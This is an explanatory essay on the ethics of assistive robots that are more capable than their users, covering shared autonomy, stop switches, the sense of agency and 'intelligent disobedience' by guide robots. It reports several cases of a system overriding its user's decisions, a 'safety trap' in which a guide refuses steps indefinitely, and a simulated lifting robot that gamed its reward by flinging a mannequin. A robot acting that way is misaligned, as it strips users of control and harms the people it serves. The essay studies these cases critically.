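# The Ethics of Assistive Robots That Outperform the People They Help

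## What it means for a robot to be more capable than the person it helps

An assistive robot is a physical machine that helps a person with daily tasks, care or recovery, at home or in an institution. People use these robots for tasks they cannot do or would rather not do, so a useful robot usually has to do something better than its user. For a long time this advantage was narrow, such as a steadier grip or a longer reach. The ethical questions get harder as the advantage extends to speed, perception and judgement while the robot still takes orders from the person it outperforms.

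Ana, an imagined user, is paralysed from the neck down and steers a robot arm by voice. She asks for the glass of water beside her bed. When the arm is halfway there, she says "left" because, from her pillow, it looks as if it will miss. A camera in the robot's palm shows that the glass is further right than it looks to her, and the software predicts that a move to the left will knock it over. The robot can correct the path before Ana has finished the word. If it obeys her instead, the water will spill on her bed. With the correction, she gets her water but may never learn that her order made no difference.

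The robot is clearly better than Ana at moving the arm, but that doesn't settle who should be in charge of it. Ana may well have wanted a robot so that fewer people would decide things for her. Suppose she had asked for whisky, and the software held a list of her medicines. The robot would again have grounds for not doing what she said, but they would be based on that list rather than on its skill with glasses.

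### Terms

The *user* is the person the robot assists, who may not be the person who bought it, set it up or operates it. In Durham, New Hampshire, a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 prompts Brian Marquis, who has dementia, to eat lunch and drink water. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that his wife Brenda found the robot by writing to a university professor. The professor's laboratory runs the pilot, a national institute on ageing funds it, and Hello Robot makes the machine. Brian is the user, and these four other parties have a stake in what the robot does to him. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) likewise lists direct users separately from caregivers, robot makers and insurers.

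*Robot autonomy* is how much the robot senses, decides and does without human input. *Personal autonomy* is how much a person governs their own life by their own values and decisions. The shared word is unfortunate because increasing a robot's autonomy can either increase or reduce the person's autonomy.

Personal autonomy also differs from independence. *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) gives the example of a man who chooses a sailor's life but needs a shipping company to hire him. The choice is his own, though he depends on others to carry it out. Ana depends on others in the same way for nearly everything. A robot can reduce her dependence on other people, but whether it also serves her autonomy depends on whose choices it carries out.

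The *capability gap* is the difference between how well a robot and a particular user perform a given task. A robot has a separate gap for each task and each user, and the gap changes when the robot's or the user's ability changes. If the user has a progressive illness, the gap widens as their abilities decline, even if the robot stays the same.

### Five kinds of advantage

"More capable" sounds like one quality. At least five are worth keeping apart, and existing robots show that they come separately.

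The plainest ways a robot can be more capable than the person it helps are strength and precision. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes training a humanoid called AIREC to lift a medical mannequin out of bed and into a wheelchair with no human help during the run. The paper lists "superhuman stability" among a robot carer's assets, whereas human carers have to lift in ways that protect their spines.

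Their simulations also show that a robot can be strong without knowing how to treat a person's body. For comparison, they trained a simplified version whose transport reward measured only how close the simulated person came to the wheelchair. On the longer of two transfer tasks, one of five training runs succeeded. In the other four, the robot acted on that reward by carrying the person upside down by the ankles, flipping the person through a full circle, or, in two runs, launching the person into the air.

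*Helix*, Figure's account of the software in its humanoid robots, describes a slow system that handles goals and a fast one that issues movement commands 200 times a second. The fast system reacts more quickly than any person could, but it doesn't choose the goals.

The third kind is perception and memory. The company's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a later version of the same software, which takes input from cameras in the robot's palms and touch sensors in its fingertips. This lets the robot detect the side of a cup that its own hand hides from everyone else in the room. A robot with excellent memory can still perceive little. In Barcelona, a robot called ARI reminds a woman named Irene of her pills and appointments, and asks whether she has done her exercises. She told the Spanish broadcaster laSexta, in *Una solución a la soledad*, that she says yes and that it is a barefaced lie. When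 the project team asked her to stage a fall, the robot raised the alarm, and it took a phone call to establish that she had been pretending.

A robot can also be better at *predicting* what will happen next, including what its user is about to do. Sorell and Draper describe Care-O-bot, a research robot for older people at home, which can learn that its user wakes at nine rather than seven and have a drink ready. It can do this from a record of past mornings, without judging whether nine is a good time to get up.

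Such a view would belong to the fifth kind, judgement about what is good for someone. Engineers can test the first four, for instance by checking whether the mannequin reaches the chair, but the person concerned partly sets the standard for the fifth. If Ana would rather have the whisky and a bad night, a system that can predict exactly how bad the night will be is better than she is at prediction, but its judgement about what is good for her is better only if we also assume that sleep matters more to her than she thinks it does.

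Much of what passes for superior judgement is probably better prediction plus an unstated assumption about what counts. UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, says its new companion humanoid recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90 percent accuracy, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). If the claim is true, the robot perceives emotions well, but it could correctly label a man as sad without knowing whether he wants company.

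People do misjudge their own good, and a friend or a doctor sometimes sees it before they do. We can't rule out in advance that a robot could too, which would be the fifth kind of capability. But a robot's success at the other four kinds doesn't show that it has this one.

### Ana, Bruno and Chen

Ana has no working arm, so even a slow, clumsy robot arm is stronger and more precise than she is. But her judgement is intact, and she knows more than any machine about what matters in her life. Real people in a similar position include Henry Evans, who was left mute and quadriplegic by a stroke in 2002. Miller and colleagues quote him as calling robots "the best hope for significant independence" for severely disabled people.

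In *Beyond Cybathlon*, Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot with an arm that they built for a wheelchair user and tested in the user's home. The robot navigates and picks up objects by itself, and the user controls the rest. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes another approach, in which sensors detect faint signals from muscles the user can no longer move and turn them into commands. Both systems combine the user's commands with the robot's own skills. Researchers have tested this arrangement mostly in laboratories.

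Bruno has moderate dementia. He walks, dresses and lifts a kettle without help, and may well do all of this better than the robot that looks after him. The robot is better at remembering things and at foreseeing what will happen if he skips lunch again. Bruno's judgement is sound about whom he likes and what he wants to eat, but unreliable about whether he has already taken his tablets. Brian Marquis is in a similar situation. His robot asks whether he wants to exercise now, waits for a yes or a no, and then plays a video. It doesn't need to lift him. A few prompts a day make a large difference to someone who would otherwise forget, so a robot that some people have likened to a coat rack can be far more capable than its user in the respect that matters.

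Chen is an able adult who bought a household robot to avoid doing chores. Chen is better than the robot at most of them, and will be for some time, but still benefits because an hour of the robot's time is worth less than an hour of Chen's. If the robot folds a towel badly, Chen can see that and fold it again. Ana can make this check only partly, and Bruno perhaps not at all. However, the robot's software may contain more information about stain removal, medicine or tax than Chen knows, and Chen may get used to asking it.

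The same robot could serve all three people, but it would help Ana with physical tasks and Bruno with remembering things. An argument that justifies correcting Bruno about his tablets doesn't also apply to Ana's whisky just because the robot is equally capable in both homes.

### What human carers already teach, and where the comparison fails

Unequal ability has long been part of care. Surgeons know more than their patients, nurses are stronger than the frail people they turn in bed, and parents can do almost everything better than a small child. Yet a surgeon still has to ask before operating. Depending on someone for help doesn't give the helper authority either. Sorell and Draper describe a middle-aged man who relies on his daughter for meals and laundry, but whose friendships are still his own business, whatever she thinks of them. They find no reason why old age would change this for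 people of sound mind. Replacing the daughter with a robot doesn't seem to change it either.

Parents decide for their small children because the children can't yet decide for themselves. Anyone who claims the same authority over an adult has to show that the adult also can't make the decision in question. The comparison clearly fails for Ana. For Bruno, it may hold for decisions about his tablets but not for his choice of visitors.

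So much carries over. Four differences might not, and they are not equally serious.

Speed is the clearest difference between a robot and a human helper. When a nurse reaches for the wrong arm, the patient has time to say so, but a controller that acts every five milliseconds leaves no time to object unless someone builds in a pause.

Sorell and Draper describe Care-O-bot as a semi-permanent fixture in one person's home, able to track where the user is and learn their routine, whereas a visiting nurse sees only an hour of the day. Spouses are also there all night, however, so constant presence is less new than it sounds. Robots also have to charge. Stretch 4 spends much of the day at its dock, and UBTech lists a battery life of two to four hours for its humanoids.

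A robot's maker can have more control over it than an employer has over a nurse. A nurse can refuse an instruction, and one nurse's bad habits stay with that nurse, whereas a maker can put the same model into every robot it sells. The maker may also be able to see into the owner's home. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that when the humanoid NEO hasn't learned a chore, an employee of its American maker, 1X, takes over with a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through the robot's cameras, and that each session helps train the company's AI. 1X designed the safeguards itself, and they are real: the owner has to schedule the session and let the employee in, lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is connected, and 1X says the robot works without data sharing.

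Finally, the robot shares none of its user's vulnerability. A carer who lifts badly hurts her own back, and she will be old herself one day. Miller and colleagues treat the robot's freedom from this vulnerability as a gain, which is reasonable because bed-to-chair transfers injure care staff. But it also removes one ordinary reason to be careful, which is that a mistake hurts both parties. How much that matters is uncertain, since training and the fear of dismissal also keep nurses careful. In any case, the risk now falls only on the user. ABC News notes that a humanoid that trips could injure a person with limited mobility.

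### Home and care robots in late 2026

The robots people live with today mostly talk, give reminders and carry things. Barcelona has bought 600 ARI robots, 500 of them for private homes. Four care homes in Slovenia are introducing robots. According to Delo's *Robot lahko dviguje tovor, ne more pa nadomestiti človeške topline*, such machines usually move laundry and meals, which leaves staff more time to help residents eat.

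Robots that lift people are still at the demonstration stage. The mannequin used with the AIREC robot weighed 15 kg. Miller and colleagues had the physical robot replay movements computed beforehand in simulation, so it did not react to the mannequin during the movement, and some replays failed. Holding a 50 kg person at half a metre would require about 375 newton-metres of torque from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's are rated at 220. Miller and colleagues regard safety as the more fundamental obstacle, because there is no guarantee that a typical neural network won't produce a dangerous movement in a slightly different situation.

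Robots have become better at household chores over the past year, though from a low base. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, puts their success at 12% of "real household tasks". eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* attributes this figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of long, realistic tasks, of which the top team completed 12.4% in full. The organisers describe BEHAVIOR-1K as a simulation benchmark in Stanford's *Call for Participation*, so the robots were not tested in real homes.

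Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports Figure's claim that in September its humanoids finished 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The trials covered tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Figure sells the robots, and even by its own count they failed in nearly half the attempts.

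NEO, a $20,000 home robot, will reach its first owners able to do only basic chores on its own, and it will be blocked from cooking. In an early press test, even with a person steering it throughout, it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, considers its touch-sensitive hands impressive but thinks it still lacks the reliable autonomy to use them on everyday chores. For now, when NEO manages something difficult, the skill may well come from a stranger controlling it through a headset.

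Reasoning software is much further along than robots' physical skills. Stanford HAI finds that leading AI models have reached or approached the human baseline on doctoral-level science questions, competition mathematics and problems that combine text and images. The two lines of work are converging. Epoch AI, a research organisation, observes that every leading company working on household tasks starts from a pretrained foundation model, which has learned from broad data before it is trained for chores. A home robot can therefore have a good deal of general knowledge well before it can use its hands reliably.

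Whether a robot surpasses a person first in judgement or in handling depends on the person. For Chen, judgement seems to come first, since the software already answers questions that Chen can't, while the robot still struggles with the dishwasher. For Ana, the gap in handling opened as soon as any robot arm could hold a cup to her mouth, long before software had judgement worth taking seriously. Bruno's gap is in memory, and a device as simple as an alarm clock was enough to open it.

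"Judgement" is also too strong a word. The benchmarks above use questions with agreed answers, and none tests whether a model can tell what would be good for a particular person. Even on questions with agreed answers, the results are uneven. Stanford HAI reports that a model won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading clock faces was right 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. So far, models have pulled ahead of people in knowledge and formal reasoning. A user who hears fluent, correct answers all day could easily mistake that lead for better judgement about what is good for them.

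## Control over a machine that acts faster than its user

When Ana's robot corrects its path before she has finished saying "left", she loses the power to steer it. She still gets the water she asked for, and the arm would presumably stop if she told it to.

For someone with an assistive robot, "control" covers at least five things:

- choosing the goal (water rather than whisky)
- directing the motion (which way the arm goes, and how fast)
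- setting standing rules (for example, that the robot never carries a hot drink over the bed)
- interrupting the robot once it has started
- feeling in control, which psychologists call the sense of agency

A user can keep some kinds of control and lose others. Bruno can say no when his robot offers him an exercise video, but someone else decided that it should offer one every morning. Chen chooses which chores a NEO does, but a stranger wearing a headset controls its movements for the difficult ones.

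For *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) built a robot arm that moves only while the user pushes a joystick, so the user can stop it at any moment. The joystick also sets the arm's speed, but at the highest level of assistance the software alone sets the direction. Using it is like working the accelerator of a car that steers itself.

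### Stopping distance

Speed mostly threatens the user's ability to direct and interrupt the machine. Suppose a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice that something is wrong and press a stop button. A robot arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 0.75 metres in that time, which could easily be the distance from a bedside table to the person's face. At 0.1 metres per second, it travels 0.15 metres.

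These assumed numbers leave out the time the arm needs to brake. They are also optimistic for many users, such as Ana, who can't press a button. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a feeding robot whose voice interface ran on Amazon's Alexa, so every spoken command had to begin with "Alexa, ask the robot to". Saying a stop command in that form would take about two seconds.

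Their robot also gives an idea of realistic speeds. In its fast setting, each joint turned at 0.8 radians per second for most movements and 0.2 when approaching the face. In its slow setting, the speeds were 0.2 and 0.1. If a single joint turns at 0.8 radians per second, a fork half a metre from it moves at 0.4 metres per second and travels 60 centimetres in 1.5 seconds. When approaching the face in the slow setting, the fork travels 7.5 centimetres in the same time. It can move faster if several joints turn together.

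Some robot controllers, like the one in Figure's humanoids, issue 200 commands a second, too many for a user to review one by one. If the user takes 1.5 seconds to reach the stop button, the controller issues 300 commands in that time. The button lets the user decide whether a movement continues, but the software controls how the robot carries it out.

### Slowing down, asking first and switching off

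Slowing the robot down gives the user more control, but it also makes every task take longer. A one-metre reach takes two seconds at 0.5 metres per second and ten seconds at 0.1, and the extra time adds up over a day for someone who relies on a robot for every cup and every bite. One participant in the feeding study mentioned slow settings he "wouldn't want in my daily life". Another was happy for the robot to decide nearly everything after a single command, but wanted to control the speed himself.

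The ratings in that study showed no statistically significant preference between fast and slow, although people eating alone tended to rate the fast setting as safer and people eating in company leaned towards the slow one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that conversation distracted the second group from the arm. That would fit their leaning towards the slow setting, because if distraction doubles the time to notice a problem, it also doubles the stopping distance. So it makes more sense to slow the robot near the body, or when the user is looking elsewhere, than to slow it everywhere.

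Another option is a control that the user must keep holding. Collier and colleagues' arm stops when the user lets go of the joystick, so the user doesn't have to find a button. The user still needs time to notice the problem, and the method doesn't suit Ana, who has nothing to hold.

A robot can also propose a movement and wait for the user's approval, so that the user's reaction time no longer matters. The feeding robot had a low-autonomy mode of roughly this kind, in which it asked the user to choose the angle for spearing the fruit, the angle for offering it and the moment to approach. Some people find this tiresome. One man with a very high spinal injury said he "didn't like having it do step by step". Approval can also go out of date, for example if a cat jumps onto the bed after the user has approved a path over it. And approval helps only if the user can judge the proposal. From her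 pillow, Ana might well reject a path that would reach the glass and approve one that would knock it over.

Standing rules are more promising for a fast machine because the user decides once and the software applies the decision at its own speed. A speed limit near the face can govern all 300 of those commands. But the user has to foresee the situation, and the robot has to recognise it. If Ana's rule is about hot drinks, for example, it may be unclear whether soup counts.

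All of these remedies assume that the robot is working properly. In August 2026 a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing reportedly lost its remote connection during a demonstration, fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that several engineers tried to restrain it and appeared to struggle to power it down. In a column for Mint (2026), Mala Bhargava makes the stronger claim that they had to pin it down to switch it off. The news coverage relies on a video that circulated online and quotes neither the engineers nor the manufacturer, so it is unclear why the engineers struggled. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction rather than to the robot acting independently.

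Bhargava wants a hardware emergency stop that cuts power to the motors and doesn't depend on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's compliance. This seems right as a minimum. It also avoids the problem in the off-switch game, a formal model of when a robot would let a person switch it off, because the software plays no part in stopping the robot.

But an off switch on the robot's body is useful only to someone who can reach it. The engineers in Beijing were able-bodied, and there were several of them. Ana would need a switch she can work from bed. This is feasible, because some participants in the feeding study operated their devices by sipping and puffing on a tube or pushing a button with their heads.

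Cutting a care robot's power can cause harm. A humanoid that balances actively will fall over, and an arm without brakes will drop what it holds. If the robot is halfway through lifting someone out of bed, losing power could seriously injure them. A care robot therefore needs a stop function that makes it hold still or set the person down gently, which usually requires working motors and software. It also needs a switch that cuts the power in case those fail.

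In the published trials, someone other than the user has often held the power to stop the robot. For example, an operator sat beside the feeding robot throughout, ready to stop it. A person who uses the same robot at home to eat alone has no operator.

### How shared autonomy works

Steering a robot arm by hand is hard even when speed is no problem. A gripper can move in three directions and rotate in three more, while an ordinary joystick has two axes, so users have to keep switching modes. One participant in the feeding study, who owned an arm without autonomous features, said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth took him about 45 minutes, compared with an average of a minute and a half in the study's trials.

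Shared autonomy is a compromise between steering by hand and leaving everything to the robot. The software infers what the user wants, works out how to reach that goal, and combines its own command with the user's. The inference can go wrong. Suppose the arm is most of the way to Ana's glass when she decides she wants her phone instead. The phone is to the left of the glass, so she says "left".

The software begins with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. The arm has been heading for the glass on her instructions, so the glass might start at 0.9 and the phone at 0.1. When she says "left", the software updates these probabilities. Suppose that someone who wants the phone would say "left" at this point 80% of the time, and that someone who wants the glass would say it 20% of the time because the angle looks wrong from the pillow. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the glass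 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the phone. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.69 for the glass and 0.31 for the phone, so the software still rates the glass as more likely, even though she wants the phone.

It then blends the two commands:

u = (1 − a) × user command + a × robot command

Here u is the arm's actual velocity, and a is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the user steers alone) to 1 (the robot does). Many systems raise a as they become more confident of the goal. Suppose a is fixed at 0.69, Ana tells the arm to move left at 0.1 metres per second, and the robot's command is to move right at the same speed. Counting leftward movement as negative, u = 0.31 × (−0.1) + 0.69 × 0.1, which is about 0.04, so the arm moves right at about four centimetres per second although Ana said "left". If a were 0.5, the two commands would cancel out and the arm would not move.

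If she says "left" again and the software counts it as fresh evidence, the probability it assigns to the phone rises to 0.64 and the arm turns round. She gets what she asked for, but only after repeating herself and watching the arm do the opposite for a second or two.

The robot acted here just as it did when it saved her from spilling the water. In both cases it received the command "left", inferred that she wanted the glass and corrected her. The software can't tell from a single word whether she misjudged the angle or changed her mind. The formula uses a single a for both cases, even though overruling her about the angle takes away only her control over the direction of the motion, which she may be glad to give up, while overruling her about the phone takes away her choice of goal.

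*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) points out another weakness of blending. The formula averages two commands without checking the result, so two safe commands can produce a dangerous one. If Ana would steer round the left side of a vase and the robot round the right, the averaged path may go straight into the vase.

They also object to systems that wait until they are sure of the goal before helping. In their feeding experiment, users steered a fork towards one of several bites on a plate. A system that waited helped only 31% of the time on average and took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start. For each possible movement, their own method estimates the remaining cost of reaching every bite, weights these costs by the probability that the user wants that bite, and picks the movement with the lowest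 expected cost. Turning the fork the right way and bringing it near the plate, for example, helps the user reach any of the bites.

Users finished faster with this method and needed less joystick input. They preferred it for feeding, though there was no statistical difference in preference for a simpler grasping task. It also improves control, because the robot can help for longer without settling on a goal that the user hasn't yet made clear. However, this model also assumes the user has one fixed goal throughout, an assumption that Ana's change of mind violates.

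### How much control users want

Many designers of shared autonomy have assumed that users will want more automation wherever it improves performance. The evidence for this is surprisingly weak.

Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, worked with ten people with spinal cord injuries for one to two hours a week over three weeks. A 2010 conference report of the trial, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, describes the set-up. The researchers put six everyday objects on two shelves, and most participants couldn't have picked up any of them unaided. They split the participants at random into two groups. One group steered the gripper manually, commanding each movement and rotation. The other clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm fetched it under their supervision.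 Of the five parts of control, the participants who clicked kept the choice of goal and gave up the motion.

By the end, both groups took about the same time per task. The group that clicked needed significantly less effort but was not correspondingly more satisfied, possibly because the manual group had a skill to learn and could feel themselves improving. Their times and numbers of commands fell markedly over the three weeks. But the study had only ten people, and each used only one mode, so differences between the people could hide or mimic a difference between the controls.

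Bhattacharjee and colleagues had each person compare several modes of a feeding robot. Ten people with mobility impairments came to the laboratory, and eight more watched videos of an actor using the robot. The researchers compared a low-autonomy mode with versions that automated one phase of feeding, either picking up the bite, timing the approach or transferring the food to the mouth, and they staged some errors. Participants agreed that the low-autonomy mode took more effort than full automation, but showed no clear preference for the partly automated versions. On average, they said they would tolerate failures to pick up a bite about 30% of the time and failures to transfer it about 25%.

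"No clear preference" means that the study found no significant difference, not that users are indifferent. A study with so few participants would probably miss any difference that wasn't large. The average may also hide a real division, because participants with more severe impairments gave significantly higher scores on the questions about autonomy. Even the low-autonomy mode planned and carried out its own movements, so the study provides little evidence about a choice between a robot that does everything by itself and one that does nothing by itself.

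Collier and colleagues measured the sense of agency directly. They had 24 people grasp objects with the arm described earlier, with the robot's share a set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. As the robot's share rose, the arm took shorter paths and participants felt less in control. Across trials, the correlation between sense of agency and path length was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer path. They felt this loss of control even though they could stop the arm at any time by releasing the joystick, which suggests that being able to interrupt the robot does not by itself make people feel in control.

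In a further test, participants used a dial to set the level of assistance, a, themselves. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in over half of the 192 trials, but the dial started at 0.5 and participants didn't touch it during the task in two thirds of trials, so the settings are weak evidence of what they wanted. More worryingly, most participants couldn't tell two levels of assistance apart when they differed by only 0.1. A robot could therefore take over a little more of the steering at each software update without the user noticing any single step.

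Collier and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to disabled users. The loss of felt control also seems to depend on more than how much the robot helps. In *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human–Robot Interaction*, Kille, Panchea and colleagues (2026) tested a powered wheelchair that participants pushed from behind. The software added some steering towards each participant's average path when pushing the chair without help. In one mode it made corrections along the whole path, and in the other its corrections faded to nothing halfway and returned near the doorway and the end point, where accuracy mattered. Performance at those points was comparable in both modes, but people felt significantly more in control in the second.

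A robot can learn someone's habits accurately and still reduce their sense of agency by holding them to those habits. The experiment measured only the person pushing the wheelchair, who in daily life would often be a carer. The person sitting in it has less control than either the pusher or the software, and the experiment didn't cover how that feels.

It also matters who else is involved. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four versions of a household robot to 21 adults aged 18 to 34 and asked how much control they would feel over each, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their statistical model starts at 3.365 for a robot that the user steers remotely. It subtracts 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and 1.996 if a third party programs or operates it, and adds back 0.980 if both are true. This gives the following predictions:

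| Robot | Acts autonomously | Third party involved | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | no | no | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | yes | no | 2.5 |
| Programmed by the manufacturer | yes | yes | 1.5 |
| Steered by a hired operator | no | yes | 1.4 |

Once a third party is involved, it makes almost no difference whether the robot acts by itself. On this model, people dislike a fully autonomous robot in large part because its program comes from the manufacturer, which keeps power over the machine after the sale. The predicted score rises to 2.6 for a user who trusts the hired operator.

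People felt a fair amount of control over the robot that the user teaches, even though it acts at its own speed. This seems to favor standing rules, but participants were also told that they could take over with a controller if they disliked what the robot did. They were not offered this option for the manufacturer's robot, which could also start chores that nobody had asked for. These differences may explain the taught robot's extra point as much as the teaching does. The participants were also rating robots they had never used, and all came from a convenience sample at one American university.

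Participants' preferences depended on the risk. For watering plants or fetching the post, they mostly favoured robots that act autonomously. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they steered themselves first and the fully autonomous one last. This preference is understandable but may be a mistake if the robot is better at the task. Some participants recognised this problem and ranked the robot they would steer lower because they doubted their ability to control it.

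### Is feeling in control enough?

According to the comparator model, a theory of the sense of agency, people compare the result of an action with the result they expected, and feel in control when the two match. If so, a robot that predicts its user well enough could make the user feel in control without taking any commands.

In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) propose "implicit control", in which the robot acts autonomously but adjusts to cues that the user gives without trying to. They analysed comments from trials of two robotic feeding systems, WAFFLE and CRAFTT. WAFFLE's user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that pick up head movements, chewing and speech. The arm waits while the person chews or talks and comes forward when they seem ready. CRAFTT uses a camera to look for signs of discomfort in the user's face, head and gaze, and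 adjusts how fast the arm approaches and how far from the mouth it stops.

Of the relevant comments, 11 of 15 about WAFFLE and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond. CRAFTT's participants didn't know which version of the robot was adapting to them, which makes their comments more convincing. But these counts don't cover everyone who took part. One annotator coded each set of comments, and some of the researchers had helped build the systems. Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments.

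Some people, however, preferred a version that waited for them to open their mouths, because they could send it a definite signal. One said that WAFFLE sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing, and others felt they had to sit unnaturally still.

There is a reasonable case for settling for the feeling of control. Giving commands takes effort, especially for someone with little movement, and a person who has to signal for every bite can't give full attention to the conversation. Yang and colleagues also cite research linking a greater sense of control to better health in older adults. If the food arrives when the person wants it and they feel in charge, a button may add little.

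A feeding machine might offer a bite every 20 seconds to a woman who happens to eat at that pace. The machine would seem to be waiting for her, and she might feel entirely in control. But if she slowed down, the next bite would still come after 20 seconds. Whether she has control depends on what would happen if she wanted something different, and on most days nothing tests this.

WAFFLE does better than this timer because it waits while she chews. But if she has swallowed and is sitting quietly because she feels slightly sick and doesn't want any more, the sensor readings may be the same as when she is ready for another bite. She might have to pretend to chew to refuse food. One participant complained that holding the robot off meant "coming up with something" to influence it.

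One of CRAFTT's participants reported feeling able to stop the robot with their reactions. As Gupta and colleagues describe the system, reactions change the arm's speed and final distance, which isn't the same as stopping it. The participant seems to have felt more control than they had. This does no harm during a meal in a laboratory, but at home, someone who believes that a grimace will stop the arm has less reason to ask for a switch, and will find out that it won't when they most need the arm to stop.

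So the feeling is worth having, but it can't replace an input that works when the robot has misread the user. Gupta and colleagues suggest that designers could combine implicit control with an explicit safety override. Ana, for example, could puff on a tube to stop the arm, but wouldn't have to signal for every bite. Someone who can't give any deliberate signal still benefits from a robot that waits while they chew, but another person has to be close enough to stop it.

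## Obedience when the robot knows better

Chen tells the household robot to throw away everything on the kitchen table. Among the junk mail are a passport and an unopened letter from the bank. A robot that follows the literal order throws it all away. A robot that serves the intention behind the order keeps the passport, because Chen wanted to get rid of rubbish and had forgotten the passport was there. The letter is a harder case, because Chen has seen it, knows it is about an overdraft and wants it gone. A robot that serves Chen's interests might keep it anyway.

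Saving the passport is barely disobedience, and Chen will be grateful for it, but keeping the letter goes against something Chen has actually decided. People who favour robots that can disobey don't always specify which kind of disobedience they mean, and an argument for the first kind doesn't justify the second.

As Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), software was already acting on users' intentions around 1970, when "Do What I Mean" programs corrected programmers' errors by guessing what they had meant to write.

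### The guide dog's veto

The guide dog is the everyday model for useful disobedience. The Seeing Eye, an American training school, describes in *Seeing Eye Dogs* how a blind handler and a dog cross a street. The handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn into the crossing or run the lights. If one is coming, the dog ignores the command until the way is clear, which trainers call intelligent disobedience.

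The dog can veto only the next few steps, only because of a physical danger that the handler can't see, and only until the danger has passed. The handler also notices the veto at once because the dog stops, whereas Ana may never learn that her robot corrected her "left". The handler still decides where to go, and a well-trained dog wouldn't refuse to walk to the pub because beer is unhealthy.

Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, propose building a robot that, like a guide dog, can disobey an unsafe command. They estimate that about 2% of blind people work with guide dogs, each of which costs over $50,000 to breed, train and place, and works for less than ten years. Their example is the command "hop up", which handlers use to urge on a dog that has stalled. Suppose the handler says it while a car is approaching. The robot needs a standing objective, such as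 keeping her safe, and an estimate of where she wants to go. It then has to infer which crossing she means to use and check whether "hop up" conflicts with her safety. If it does, the robot can wait for the car to pass or lead her to another crossing.

For Mirsky and Stone, intelligent disobedience requires some idea of where the user is going, so a wheelchair that refuses to hit a wall doesn't qualify. They want a robot to have "the last word" in specific, hazardous situations, and acknowledge that this may conflict with its handler's autonomy. Intelligent disobedience is still mostly an aspiration. *See Spot Guide* (2024), which compares a guide dog's skills with those of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, lists it as only "possible" for the robot.

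Later work extends the idea well beyond the kerb. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a guide robot that could safely take the next turn but predicts that the route will lead to a crossing its handler can't manage, so it proposes a different route now. The proposal still serves the handler's goal, and she can reject it. Another of Mirsky's examples is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The guide dog analogy doesn't support this example, because the user has seen and rejected the correction and there is plenty of time to ask again.

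Mirsky suggests studying such systems only where the machine and the person fully share goals, within clearly defined boundaries, and with human designers keeping ultimate control. Assuming shared goals removes most of the hard cases, such as Chen's letter. Leaving ultimate control with the designers also means the user doesn't have it.

A veto used only to prevent harm can still leave a person stuck. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model a handler who proposes steps and a guide who obeys or refuses. The handler can recognise a step that reaches her goal, but can't tell which of the other steps are harmful. She scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The guide scores 1 for refusing a harmful step, −1 for refusing a harmless one, and nothing for getting her to the goal.

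If a safe path exists, the handler reaches the goal when both play their best strategies, because she can keep proposing the right step and the guide loses a point for every wrongful refusal. If none exists, the pair are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where the guide refuses harmful steps for ever, scoring each time, and the handler never arrives. Likewise, a care robot that its makers score only on preventing falls would score very well with a user who never left her chair.

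In the model, the guide always recognises harm correctly and the street doesn't change. Hornig and Mirsky note that real systems make mistakes. A robot that mistook a safe crossing for a dangerous one could hold its handler at the kerb.

### Learning what the user wants

A guide dog is useful because it sees cars that its handler can't. A robot could also learn its user's preferences well enough to notice when an order conflicts with them. Milli and colleagues analyzed whether such a robot should obey the order.

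In their model, a person orders an action in each round, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both want the person to get what she prefers. Only she knows her preferences, so the robot has to infer them from her orders. The model represents preferences as weights on the features of each option, such as how hot, sweet or strong a drink is.

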